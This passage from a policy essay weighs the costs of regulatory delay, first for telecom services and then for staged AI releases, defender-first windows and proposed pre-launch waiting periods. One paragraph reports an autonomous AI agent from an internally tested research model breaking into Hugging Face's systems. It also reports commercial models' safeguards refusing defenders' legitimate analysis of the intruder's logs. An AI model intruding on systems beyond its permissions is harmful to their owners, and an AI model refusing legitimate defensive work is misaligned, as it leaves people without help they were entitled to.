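Hausman's estimates rely on consumer surplus, as Peltzman's study of drugs did. For voice messaging, he used subscriptions and prices in 18 states from 1991 to 1994. Strong demand in a state can push up the price there, making customers look less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this, he used prices in other states to isolate the part of each state's price that reflected the technology's cost. He found that a 1 percent rise in price reduced subscriptions by about 1.6 percent.

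The harder step is to guess how many people would still buy at prices that nobody has ever charged. Hausman's cautious method extends demand in a straight line from the actual price:

S = ½ × (P / e) × Q

Here P is the price, Q is the quantity sold and e is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. P/e is how far the price would have to rise before nobody bought the service. Voice messaging cost about $8 a month, so with e at 1.61 the last customer would leave at about $13. With 16 million subscribers, the surplus comes to $480 million a year. If customers instead stay equally sensitive at every price, some would pay far more than $13, and Hausman's estimate rises to $1.27 billion.

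| | Voice messaging | Cellular telephones |
|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | 5–7 years | 7–10 years |
| Yearly value to customers, straight line | $0.48 billion | $24.2 billion |
| Yearly value to customers, curved demand | $1.27 billion | $49.8 billion |
| Loss in one year of delay if the price had been 50 percent higher | $1.0–1.1 billion (1988) | $33.5 billion (1983) |
| The same, with half the demand | Not estimated | $16.7 billion (1983) |

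*Dollars are mostly those of 1994. The last two rows use the curved demand.*

Hausman puts the total loss from the cellular delay at close to $100 billion. Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had earlier estimated it at about $85 billion.

The curved estimate for cellular is the least reliable figure in the table. Demand was so insensitive to price that the area under the curve is infinite, so Hausman had to cut it off at the prices and sales of 1985. He also raised the straight-line estimate from $24 billion to $31 billion because, he wrote, it implied that nobody would pay more than $97 a month, although some cities had bills of $125. This seems to be a mistake. By his own formula, $97 is how far the price could rise above its average of about $49 before the last customer left, so the line runs up to about $146. That is consistent with the $125 bills, so the original estimate did not need to be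 raised.

### How much of the loss was real?

The economist Ariel Pakes, in comments published with Hausman's paper, accepted the rough size of the losses but trusted the simple straight-line calculations more than the statistics behind the larger estimates. He found it hard to imagine, for example, that the keenest user of voice messaging would not have paid another $5 a month. But he objected that Hausman had not considered the delay's possible benefits. An early start might have let one company dominate the market, or raise the price of a competing service that it also sold. Pakes doubted that a well-meaning regulator would let such harms grow very large, since it could still regulate the company later.

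Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, made two stronger objections. The first was that Hausman had greatly understated how expensive an earlier service would have been. A cellular handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, a far bigger difference than the 50 percent Hausman allowed for.

When the price of a handset is spread over three years, as Hausman does, the 1983 phone cost about $65 a month more than the 1991 one. With straight-line demand, that would cut the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the actual cost from $97 a month to $32. Because a higher cost reduces both the number of customers and the benefit to each, the surplus would fall by about nine tenths, from $24 billion a year to less than $3 billion. An earlier launch might, however, have made handsets cheaper sooner by giving manufacturers a mass market. The delay still looks expensive,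 but $100 billion is probably much too high.

Rosston's other objection was that the FCC had used the time to reach a better decision. In the mid-1970s it planned to license one cellular company in each area, but it waited and ended up licensing two. The second company was a benefit, though probably a smaller one than the loss from the delay. By Hausman's figures, customers who pay 50 percent more for cellular service still get two thirds of its value. If a monopoly had charged that much more and the market had stayed the same size, competition would have had to last about 20 years to make up for ten years without service. A fast-growing market would shorten that period, but the FCC could also have licensed one company at first and a second later.

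Rosston suggested that the refusal of voice messaging may also have been a bargaining tool to push the telephone companies into opening their networks to competitors. Hausman answered that customers were the "ultimate pawns" in such a game. More competition might have been worth more than voice mail, as Rosston says, but neither of them estimated the value of that competition.

The FCC's original worry about hidden subsidies was reasonable, because under rate-of-return regulation a company can charge local customers for any cost it manages to assign to them. Hausman calculated that such a subsidy would have wasted less than $100,000, since people hardly change their use of local service when its price changes. That figure leaves out the money that would have moved from customers to the company, which Rosston thought could be large. Hausman had a connection to the industry, having testified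 for the local telephone companies in a later dispute with the FCC over the prices they could charge competitors.

As with drugs, few people would have noticed the losses at the time. When AT&T was broken up, one of its forecasts was for about one million American cellular subscribers in 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. The government's telephone price index, which left out cellular service, rose by 8.5 percent from 1988 to 1996. Hausman's version, which included cellular and the benefit of voice messaging, fell by about 10 percent over the same period. A regulator that judged its performance by the official index would have missed most of the benefit of new services and most of the harm from delaying them.

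### Services that companies did not create

Hausman studied two successful services that eventually arrived, but regulation can also discourage companies from creating services at all. Prieger (2002), in *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services*, tested this using a period when the FCC temporarily applied lighter rules. His two-stage statistical model covers how often companies create new services and how long regulation then delays each one. During the lighter period, companies created 60 to 99 percent more services than the model predicts they would have under the stricter rules. Over the whole study, he estimates that customers would have had 62 percent more new services without the regulation.

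This is better evidence than a simple count of services over time, because the rules changed while the industry stayed much the same. But it still relies on a model's prediction, and the model may have missed changes in demand for telephone services while regulation was lighter. The count also treats a minor calling feature as equal to voice mail, so 62 percent more services could mean a much smaller gain for customers, or a larger one.

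A slow review can also delay a new service by more than the time the review takes. Prieger, in *Endogenous Regulatory Delay and the Timing of Product Innovation*, shows that when the cost of developing a service is falling over time, an extra day of review delays its introduction by more than a day. A simple version of the argument shows why. A company can develop a service now or wait for cheaper technology, but waiting postpones its income. If a slow review will postpone the income anyway, starting early is worth less, so the company waits longer before it starts. Suppose the development cost falls at a steady rate g, the company discounts the future at a rate r, and it can apply for permission only after developing the service. The launch is then later by

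total delay = review time × (1 + r/g)

With r at 10 percent a year and g at 20 percent, a 12-month review delays the launch by 18 months. The regulator's files would not show the other six months, because they come before the company applies.

*Product Innovation, Signaling, and Endogenous Regulatory Delay* (Prieger, 2007) adds a model in which a company can time an innovation to show the regulator how costly delay would be, and the regulator responds by deciding faster. Data from a few Midwestern states are consistent with the model. If regulators respond this way, the services that wait longest tend to be those whose delay costs the company least, so multiplying the average wait by the average value of a service would overstate the loss.

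*The Rules of the Road or Roadblocks on the Information Highway* (Prieger and Heil, 2008) reviews this research and concludes that lighter regulation encourages telephone companies to offer new services and to find cheaper ways of providing existing ones.

### Late prices and late services

Lag in repricing and delay in approval had quite different effects on the same telephone companies. Under Hausman's curved demand, voice messaging customers would have lost between 13 and 21 percent of the service's value to them if the price had been 50 percent too high, while the ban deprived them of all of it. A lag between reviews rarely leaves prices that far off, and in the state records it sometimes also brought lower costs and more modern networks.

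A lag can even encourage new services. *A model for regulated product innovation and introduction with application to telecommunications* found that companies created more of them under price caps than under rate-of-return regulation. The likely reason is that a company with a successful service can keep some of the profit until the next review. Hausman makes a similar argument against the FCC's 1996 rule that local telephone companies had to sell parts of their service to competitors at cost. Suppose a company spends $10 million on each of two new services, and one fails. If it must sell the successful one at cost, it gets back $10 million of the $20 million it spent. Anticipating this, it would try neither. (Rosston disputed this reading of the rule and said that states could allow for such risks when they set the prices.)

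In both cases, the FCC worried mainly about prices and market power. It could learn little about either by keeping the services off the market, and it could have changed the prices or licensed more competitors after sales began. A defective drug or a dangerous AI model may do harm that no later decision can reverse, so delay could be justified for them even though it was wasteful for voice mail.

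Even when an early launch threatened competition, regulators had alternatives to delay. In most cities, the local telephone company was ready to offer cellular service a year or two before the other license holder. Regulators in Boston and Washington made the telephone company wait until both could start. Elsewhere, the telephone company started at once, and its rival could resell that service under its own brand until its own network was ready. Hausman reports that the head start did no lasting harm to competition, and by 1996 the later entrant had more subscribers than the telephone company in many cities.

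## Releasing AI models in stages

The FCC's delay kept cellular service from everyone. An AI developer worried about a new model can instead release a weaker version first, or give the full version to a few users and widen access later. Either kind of staged release gives the developer time to learn how people might misuse the model, and gives everyone else time to prepare.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs of English. It feared that people would use the full version to produce deceptive text in bulk, so at first it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), an update on the project. The full version, with 1.5 billion, came out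 on November 5, 264 days after the announcement.

In a paper quoted by VentureBeat, the researchers wrote that staggering the releases would leave time to analyze the risks, and that what they learned from the smaller models could guide their decisions about the larger ones. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might still change its plan to release the last one.

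Outside partners studied the models between stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could get the model to write propaganda by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on texts of their choice. OpenAI also looked for real misuse, and by November it had found no strong evidence of any.

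That result is hard to interpret. Perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since people do not recognize a successful fake. OpenAI released GPT-2 only in stages, so there is no all-at-once release of the same model to compare it with.

The delay also became less useful as others built similar models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

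The episode is a little more useful as a test of method. The Cornell ratings are the kind of evidence that a stage should produce, because they were directly relevant to whether to take the next step. But they measured only how convincing the text was. A larger model can also gain an ability that the smaller ones lack, which experience with the smaller ones will not reveal.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

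On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

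A model that finds software flaws can help the people who fix them or the people who exploit them. Anthropic therefore created a defender-first window, a period in which only selected defenders have access to such a model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

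Anthropic also wanted time to build safeguards that would detect and block dangerous requests, so that it could eventually offer models of this class to everybody. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable model, where a failure would do less harm.

On June 9, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. This was much sooner than the announcement might have suggested. mythos.one, an unofficial guide to the models, reports that Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A second version, Mythos 5, lifts those safeguards in some areas for trusted partners.

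### What the nine weeks bought

On May 22, about two and a half weeks before the launch, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with the help of an earlier Anthropic model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91 percent were real and that 62 percent were both real and high or critical. A post on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list quotes Anthropic's totals for flaws of every severity, with 1,596 reported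 to maintainers and 97 of them, about 6 percent, patched.

Maintainers can fix a flaw only after someone has confirmed it, described it and sent it to them, and many were already short of time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but the true average is probably longer, because the project was only six weeks old and the flaws already patched were likely to be the ones that were quick to fix.

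Companies that maintain their own code can patch it faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, so at least some of the benefit to defenders did not depend on exclusive access to Mythos Preview.

The window was also shorter than the industry's usual 90-day wait between reporting a flaw and publishing it, which gives the maintainer time to write a patch and users time to install it. A flaw that Anthropic reported on the day it announced Glasswing would still have been within its 90 days when Fable 5 launched. Patching was therefore far from finished in June, and the wider release was possible because of the new safeguards. In its May update, Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards yet.

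### Counting the fixes in November

After the launch, flaws were still being found faster than they were fixed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws as of November 2. The ledger listed 7,349 of 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the rest of VulnCheck's breakdown: 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

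Anthropic (2026) gives a higher count for the same date, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported in 680 projects. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains most of the discrepancy. The 629 include every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
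|---|---|---|
| Found, including unchecked ones | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The ledger seems to lag behind actual patching. VulnCheck's most damaging statistic is that the number of flaws marked fixed there rose by only 15, from 202 to 217, between early September and November. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by VulnCheck's researcher, records that Anthropic's dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws in September. By that count, maintainers patched another 208 in the next two months. Even so, seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch in November.

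Neither count includes flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners found in their own products and fixed quietly. Those may be the largest benefit of the window, but outsiders can't measure it. (VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen points out, which may help explain its sharp tone.)

The flaws were also less dangerous than their number suggests. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published, the project rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Each mistaken report takes up time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

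VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of 442 published flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, and it reads this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful program would also produce a low number, because a flaw is usually published once a patch exists, and early patching is supposed to prevent exploitation.

By October the main obstacle was a shortage of reviewers and maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It had also sent nearly 5,000 reports without checking them first, at the request of some projects. A longer window would have allowed more checking and patching, but more reviewers and maintainers could have done the same work in less time, much as hiring more FDA staff sped up drug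 reviews.

### How far ahead was it?

A head start is useful only while others lack a comparable model. The length of Anthropic's lead depends on whether one measures skill at finding flaws in code or at exploiting them, which means working out how to use a flaw to take control of a machine or steal data.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), an outside review, combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a clear advance, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

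Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. This may reflect a better model, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free usage, and organizations might have found many of these flaws by spending the same amount on older models. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI thinks the practical improvement was largely fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, which save people time.

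Others thought that Anthropic had little or no lead. In mid-May, Axios reported that outside testing suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic public relations move. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check.

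Epoch AI's partial explanation is that some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and some used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the version that Glasswing partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. But Schneier's claim is about finding flaws, and Epoch AI's evidence on that is less conclusive.

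So Anthropic's nearest rival took between five weeks and several months to catch up, depending on the skill and the test. Attackers may take longer to get a comparable model if OpenAI also limits who can use its most capable version. They can more easily get an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models performed about as well on its cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

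Anthropic now acts as if undisclosed flaws will not stay secret for long. In November it announced that it would cut its waiting period before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30 (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because someone else's AI is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which also suggests that this is becoming more likely.

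### Whom does withholding delay?

In Commey's model, withholding an AI model delays only those who can't get something similar another way. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the model, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, but a small hospital or a volunteer software maintainer usually can't. Restriction may therefore delay defenders more than it delays the most capable attackers.

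Commey assumes that each group obtains a substitute at a random time, with a constant annual rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. The average waits are then about 13 and 17 months. A year into the restriction, a sophisticated attacker has a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and an ordinary defender has a 50 percent chance. Releasing the AI model on the first day would have raised both chances to 100 percent, adding more for the defender (50 points) than for the attacker (39).

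This does not establish that release is better. Opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easily available, have almost no substitute for the model, so release gives them nearly its full benefit. Restriction mainly defends against them. The comparison between defenders and sophisticated attackers can also reverse. If sophisticated attackers found substitutes at a rate of only 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add 82 percentage points to the attackers' chances and 22 to the defenders'.

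Commey compares four policies: controlled access to the model, a period of access for defenders followed by public release, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions. Controlled access was best in 8 percent of cases when Commey varied the assumptions narrowly and in 32 percent when he varied them widely. These percentages are shares of the assumptions tried, not probabilities that a policy is right. The rates are also illustrative, because nobody has measured how long real attackers or defenders take to find a substitute.

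An incident in July 2026 shows how safeguards can delay a defender. An autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff first tried to use commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

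The intrusion came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never released and was testing internally with reduced safeguards. Delaying a model's launch does not protect anyone from what it does inside the developer's own systems, so a longer restricted stage may need better containment as well as fewer users.

### The odds of a head start

A defender-first window achieves its purpose if defenders put their protection in place before attackers obtain a comparable model and before the developer releases its own. Commey gives the probability of this as

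P = m / (m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)w))

Here m is the rate at which defenders deploy their protection, s is the rate at which attackers catch up, both per year, and w is the length of the window in years. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would finish first if there were no time limit. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

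If s is 0.95 and the window is three months, defenders who take three months on average (m = 4) have a 57 percent chance of a head start, and those who take a year on average (m = 1) have a 20 percent chance. The table also covers a one-year window and a window as long as the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | 9-week window | 3-month window | 1-year window |
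|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (m = 4) | 46% | 57% | 80% |
| About 5 months (m = 2.5) | 33% | 42% | 70% |
| 1 year (m = 1) | 15% | 20% | 44% |

In a short window, the attackers' speed matters little. Even if they could never catch up, the three-month figures would rise only from 57 to 63 percent and from 20 to 22 percent. Most failures happen because defenders run out of time before the release. Speeding up the defenders helps in windows of any length, but extending the window helps less and less as attackers gain time too.

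We can roughly estimate m for open-source software from Anthropic's counts. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22 and knew of 421 patches by early September. Even if all 421 were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers had patched only about a quarter of those flaws after about three and a half months. That puts m at about 1 at most, the slowest row of the table. The true rate would be higher if Anthropic missed many patches or many reports were mistaken. It would be lower if we counted a flaw as closed only once users had installed the patch. Companies like Mozilla, which fix and distribute their own software, probably have an m nearer the top row's, or higher.

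These odds are for one typical defender. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw in a network, so even a 57 percent chance of fixing each flaw in time would leave many organizations exposed. But partners can start with the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software, and the window may be worthwhile if they fix those, even if they fix few of the rest.

The formula also assumes that the head start ends at release, which is too pessimistic for Mythos. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards still kept ordinary users from much of the model's hacking ability. Defenders keep part of their advantage as long as those safeguards hold and no rival releases an equivalent model without them. In the autumn, defenders may still have had a head start over opportunistic attackers.

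Commey assumes that attackers catch up at random, one at a time. If another developer published the weights of a comparable model, all attackers would catch up on the same day. If that happened six months after the restriction began and nobody had a substitute before then, defenders with an m of 4 would have an 86 percent chance of being ready, and those with an m of 1 a 39 percent chance. A developer that expects such a release has a date to work toward, and little reason to keep its own model from defenders once it happens.

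### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers that it controls or rents, so it can tighten the safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. OpenAI gave up these powers over GPT-2 when it published the weights. Anyone could then copy the weights, and a developer that later discovers a danger cannot delete the copies.

A drug's manufacturer can stop selling it and ask pharmacies to return their stock. This can take years, as the Avastin and Makena cases show, but patients eventually stop taking the drug. Running an AI model doesn't use up its weights, however, and anyone with a copy can make more. OpenAI therefore couldn't reverse any stage of GPT-2's release, and economic models of option value give the most reason to wait when a step is irreversible. That reason is much weaker for a hosted model, although the developer still can't undo an attack that has already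 happened or be sure that nobody will steal the weights.

Developers often skip this kind of stage. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI released the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the same day they announced each model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights 11 days later. In that time, a developer would find blatant problems but few subtle ones.

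Only people with enough computing power can run a model after its weights are published. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run Kimi K3, which puts it out of reach of a small hospital and most casual criminals. This protection against misuse weakens as computing gets cheaper and developers make smaller versions.

Safeguards built into open weights are also weaker than those on a hosted service, because a skilled user can remove them. Commey points out that removable safeguards can still deter opportunistic misuse, and that they are worthwhile if this benefit outweighs the inconvenience to legitimate users.

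### Moving from one stage to the next

Drug trials also give a drug to more people as evidence grows, but the drug stays the same in every phase. OpenAI's early users had a weaker version of GPT-2, so their experience could only suggest what the full version might do. Glasswing was closer to a drug trial in this respect, because its partners used the model that Anthropic was worried about.

Anthropic's partners were not typical users, though, much as the people in a drug trial differ from later patients. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were not going to use Mythos Preview to commit crimes, so their work could show how well the model finds flaws but revealed little about how criminals would try to get around its safeguards. Anthropic's plan to test the safeguards on a less dangerous public model was a better way to learn that. The company could also pay outside experts to attack the safeguards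 during the restricted stage.

A trial phase also has a planned size and a result it must achieve. A developer that releases a model to the public before its safeguards have a track record is more like a drug company with accelerated approval, because once customers depend on the model, the developer may not restrict it again even if the evidence is disappointing.

A restricted stage can also become permanent. In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a standing program with three tiers of access for security professionals. This may be sensible, since defenders will need fewer restrictions than the public as long as safeguards block legitimate security work. But Commey notes that controlled access also protects a developer's revenue and its hold over customers, and these benefits continue whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer.

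Commey therefore suggests tying a defender-first window to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of the open-source software that others depend on. This rule would have been hard to meet in Glasswing, where maintainers had patched 6 percent of the reported open-source flaws shortly before the wider launch. It would also need an exception for cases where attackers get an equivalent model before defenders reach the milestones. Restricting the original model would then no longer hold those attackers back, and it would leave defenders outside the program without a tool they now need more.

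## Waiting periods before an AI model is launched or used

A waiting period requires the developer to let a fixed minimum time pass before it launches a finished model or uses it for some stated purpose. The period ends on a set date, whereas a defender-first window can end when the developer judges that defenders are ready or when they reach a milestone. Outsiders can check a date more easily than readiness, but the period ends whether or not anyone has used the time well.

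### Rules for launching a model

As of early December 2026, no federal law in the United States makes a developer wait before launching a model. The main federal arrangement is voluntary. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance.

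The order's wait of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives a model to "other trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, so it can delay defenders as well as attackers. Summaries often describe the wait as coming before the model's release, but the public launch may be later than the release to partners. The government may also finish in fewer than 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

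CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the agencies had finished the framework in August but had not published it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner considers the arrangement a de facto licensing system rather than a purely voluntary one. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how hard it would be for a company to decline.

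The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The announced terms don't require a minimum wait before release or let CAISI block a model.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The NSA would share advice, but the developer could ignore it. The bill doesn't require the NSA to finish testing before the launch.

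The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House by Representative Jay Obernolte, relies more on continuing oversight than on a waiting period before launch. Large developers would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also required a report on each new model, but the developer could publish it on launch day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this largely matches recent state laws.

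A further proposal would give an official evaluator a deadline and let the developer launch if the evaluator missed it.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require developers to wait before launching a model either. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model meets the law's test for "systemic risk," which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but doesn't need permission to launch it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can have a model restricted or recalled.

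| Rule and status | Who waits | How long | What happens meanwhile | Who can refuse | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14409** (in force, voluntary) | Developers that take part, for models the NSA designates | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | The government has access | Nobody, under the order | The developer may release the model |
| **CAISI agreements** (voluntary, since 2024) | Companies that signed | No announced minimum | CAISI tests major models | Nobody | Launch doesn't depend on the tests |
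| **Secure AI Act** (bill) | Developers of models that pose serious risks | At least 21 days | The NSA tests the model and gives advice | Nobody | The developer may launch, even if tests are unfinished |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | Large frontier developers | No set number of days in the framework and audit duties | The developer assesses risks under its own framework | The developer, under that framework | Audits continue every year |
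| **Launch if the evaluator is late** (proposal) | Developers whose models need evaluation | Until the evaluator's deadline | The evaluator tests the model | Nobody, once the deadline has passed | The developer may launch |
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | Nobody; developers must notify | No wait | The developer evaluates the model and reduces risks | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | Launch needs no approval |

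Neither American bill has become law. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Both bills will lapse then unless members reintroduce them.

### What the drug record suggests

Officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have compared the testing of AI models with the approval of drugs. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants outside experts to test frontier models and the government to be able to block dangerous ones. His main example of such oversight is the agency that certifies aircraft. He also complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and worries that regulators will be too slow for the medicines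 AI helps to discover.

Under the American rules in the table, a developer never needs a regulator's permission, whereas a drug company today does. The rules are closer to the 1938 drug law, which let a company sell a drug if officials did nothing. But that law also let officials postpone or refuse an application, and Warner's bill would not let the NSA do either.

A rule that lets the developer launch when the waiting period ends puts pressure on the evaluator to finish, but it also rewards a developer for answering questions slowly. A rule that forbids a launch until the evaluator agrees gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate. However, the evaluator then has less reason to hurry, and may fear blame for approving an unsafe model more than for holding back a safe one. A compromise would be to choose between these rules according to whether the developer can undo the launch. The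 developer could launch a hosted model if the evaluator is late, since it can still withdraw the model, but would need the evaluator's agreement before releasing a model's weights.

Under Warner's bill, a developer that refused access would be fined at least $100,000 for each day it sold the model without the NSA's advice. Developers in the FRONTIER Act's largest class have revenue above $5 billion over three years, or more than about $4.6 million a day. The minimum fine would be at most about 2 percent of their revenue, so some might prefer to pay it.

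The second lesson from drugs is that a waiting period does little good without enough reviewers. Suppose one team can test one model at a time and needs ten days for each. If three companies submit models on the same day, the team finishes on days 10, 20 and 30. With a 21-day wait, the third model launches when its tests have barely begun. Extending the wait to 30 days would give the team time to finish but would delay all three models. With a second team, the third model's tests would finish on day 20, and the wait could stay at 21 days.

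CAISI would need much more capacity to take on a larger role. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year. OpenAI's proposed blueprint for governing frontier AI depends on a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists obligations without saying what must be in place first. The FRONTIER Act would license private organizations to assess the largest developers, which could add reviewers faster than the government could hire them. Evidence from the FDA suggests that industry fees did not make reviewers lenient, but drug companies could not choose their reviewer. If an AI developer can choose among private assessors, it may look for a lenient one.

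Deadlines are the third concern. FDA officials may have run short of time to work out warnings and safeguards for drugs approved just before a user-fee deadline. Warner's 21 days have to cover both the NSA's tests and the developer's response to them, so a serious finding on day 20 would leave the developer one day to fix the problem. A rule could set separate periods for testing and repair, or allow short extensions.

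### What testers can learn in a few weeks

The earlier formula for learning by waiting, 1 − exp(−kt), helps to compare the proposed lengths. The table gives the chance of finding a problem in time for three illustrative values of k, the monthly rate of learning:

| Length of wait | Hard to find (k = 0.3) | Moderate (k = 1) | Easy to find (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 37% | 75% |
| 21 days | 19% | 50% | 87% |
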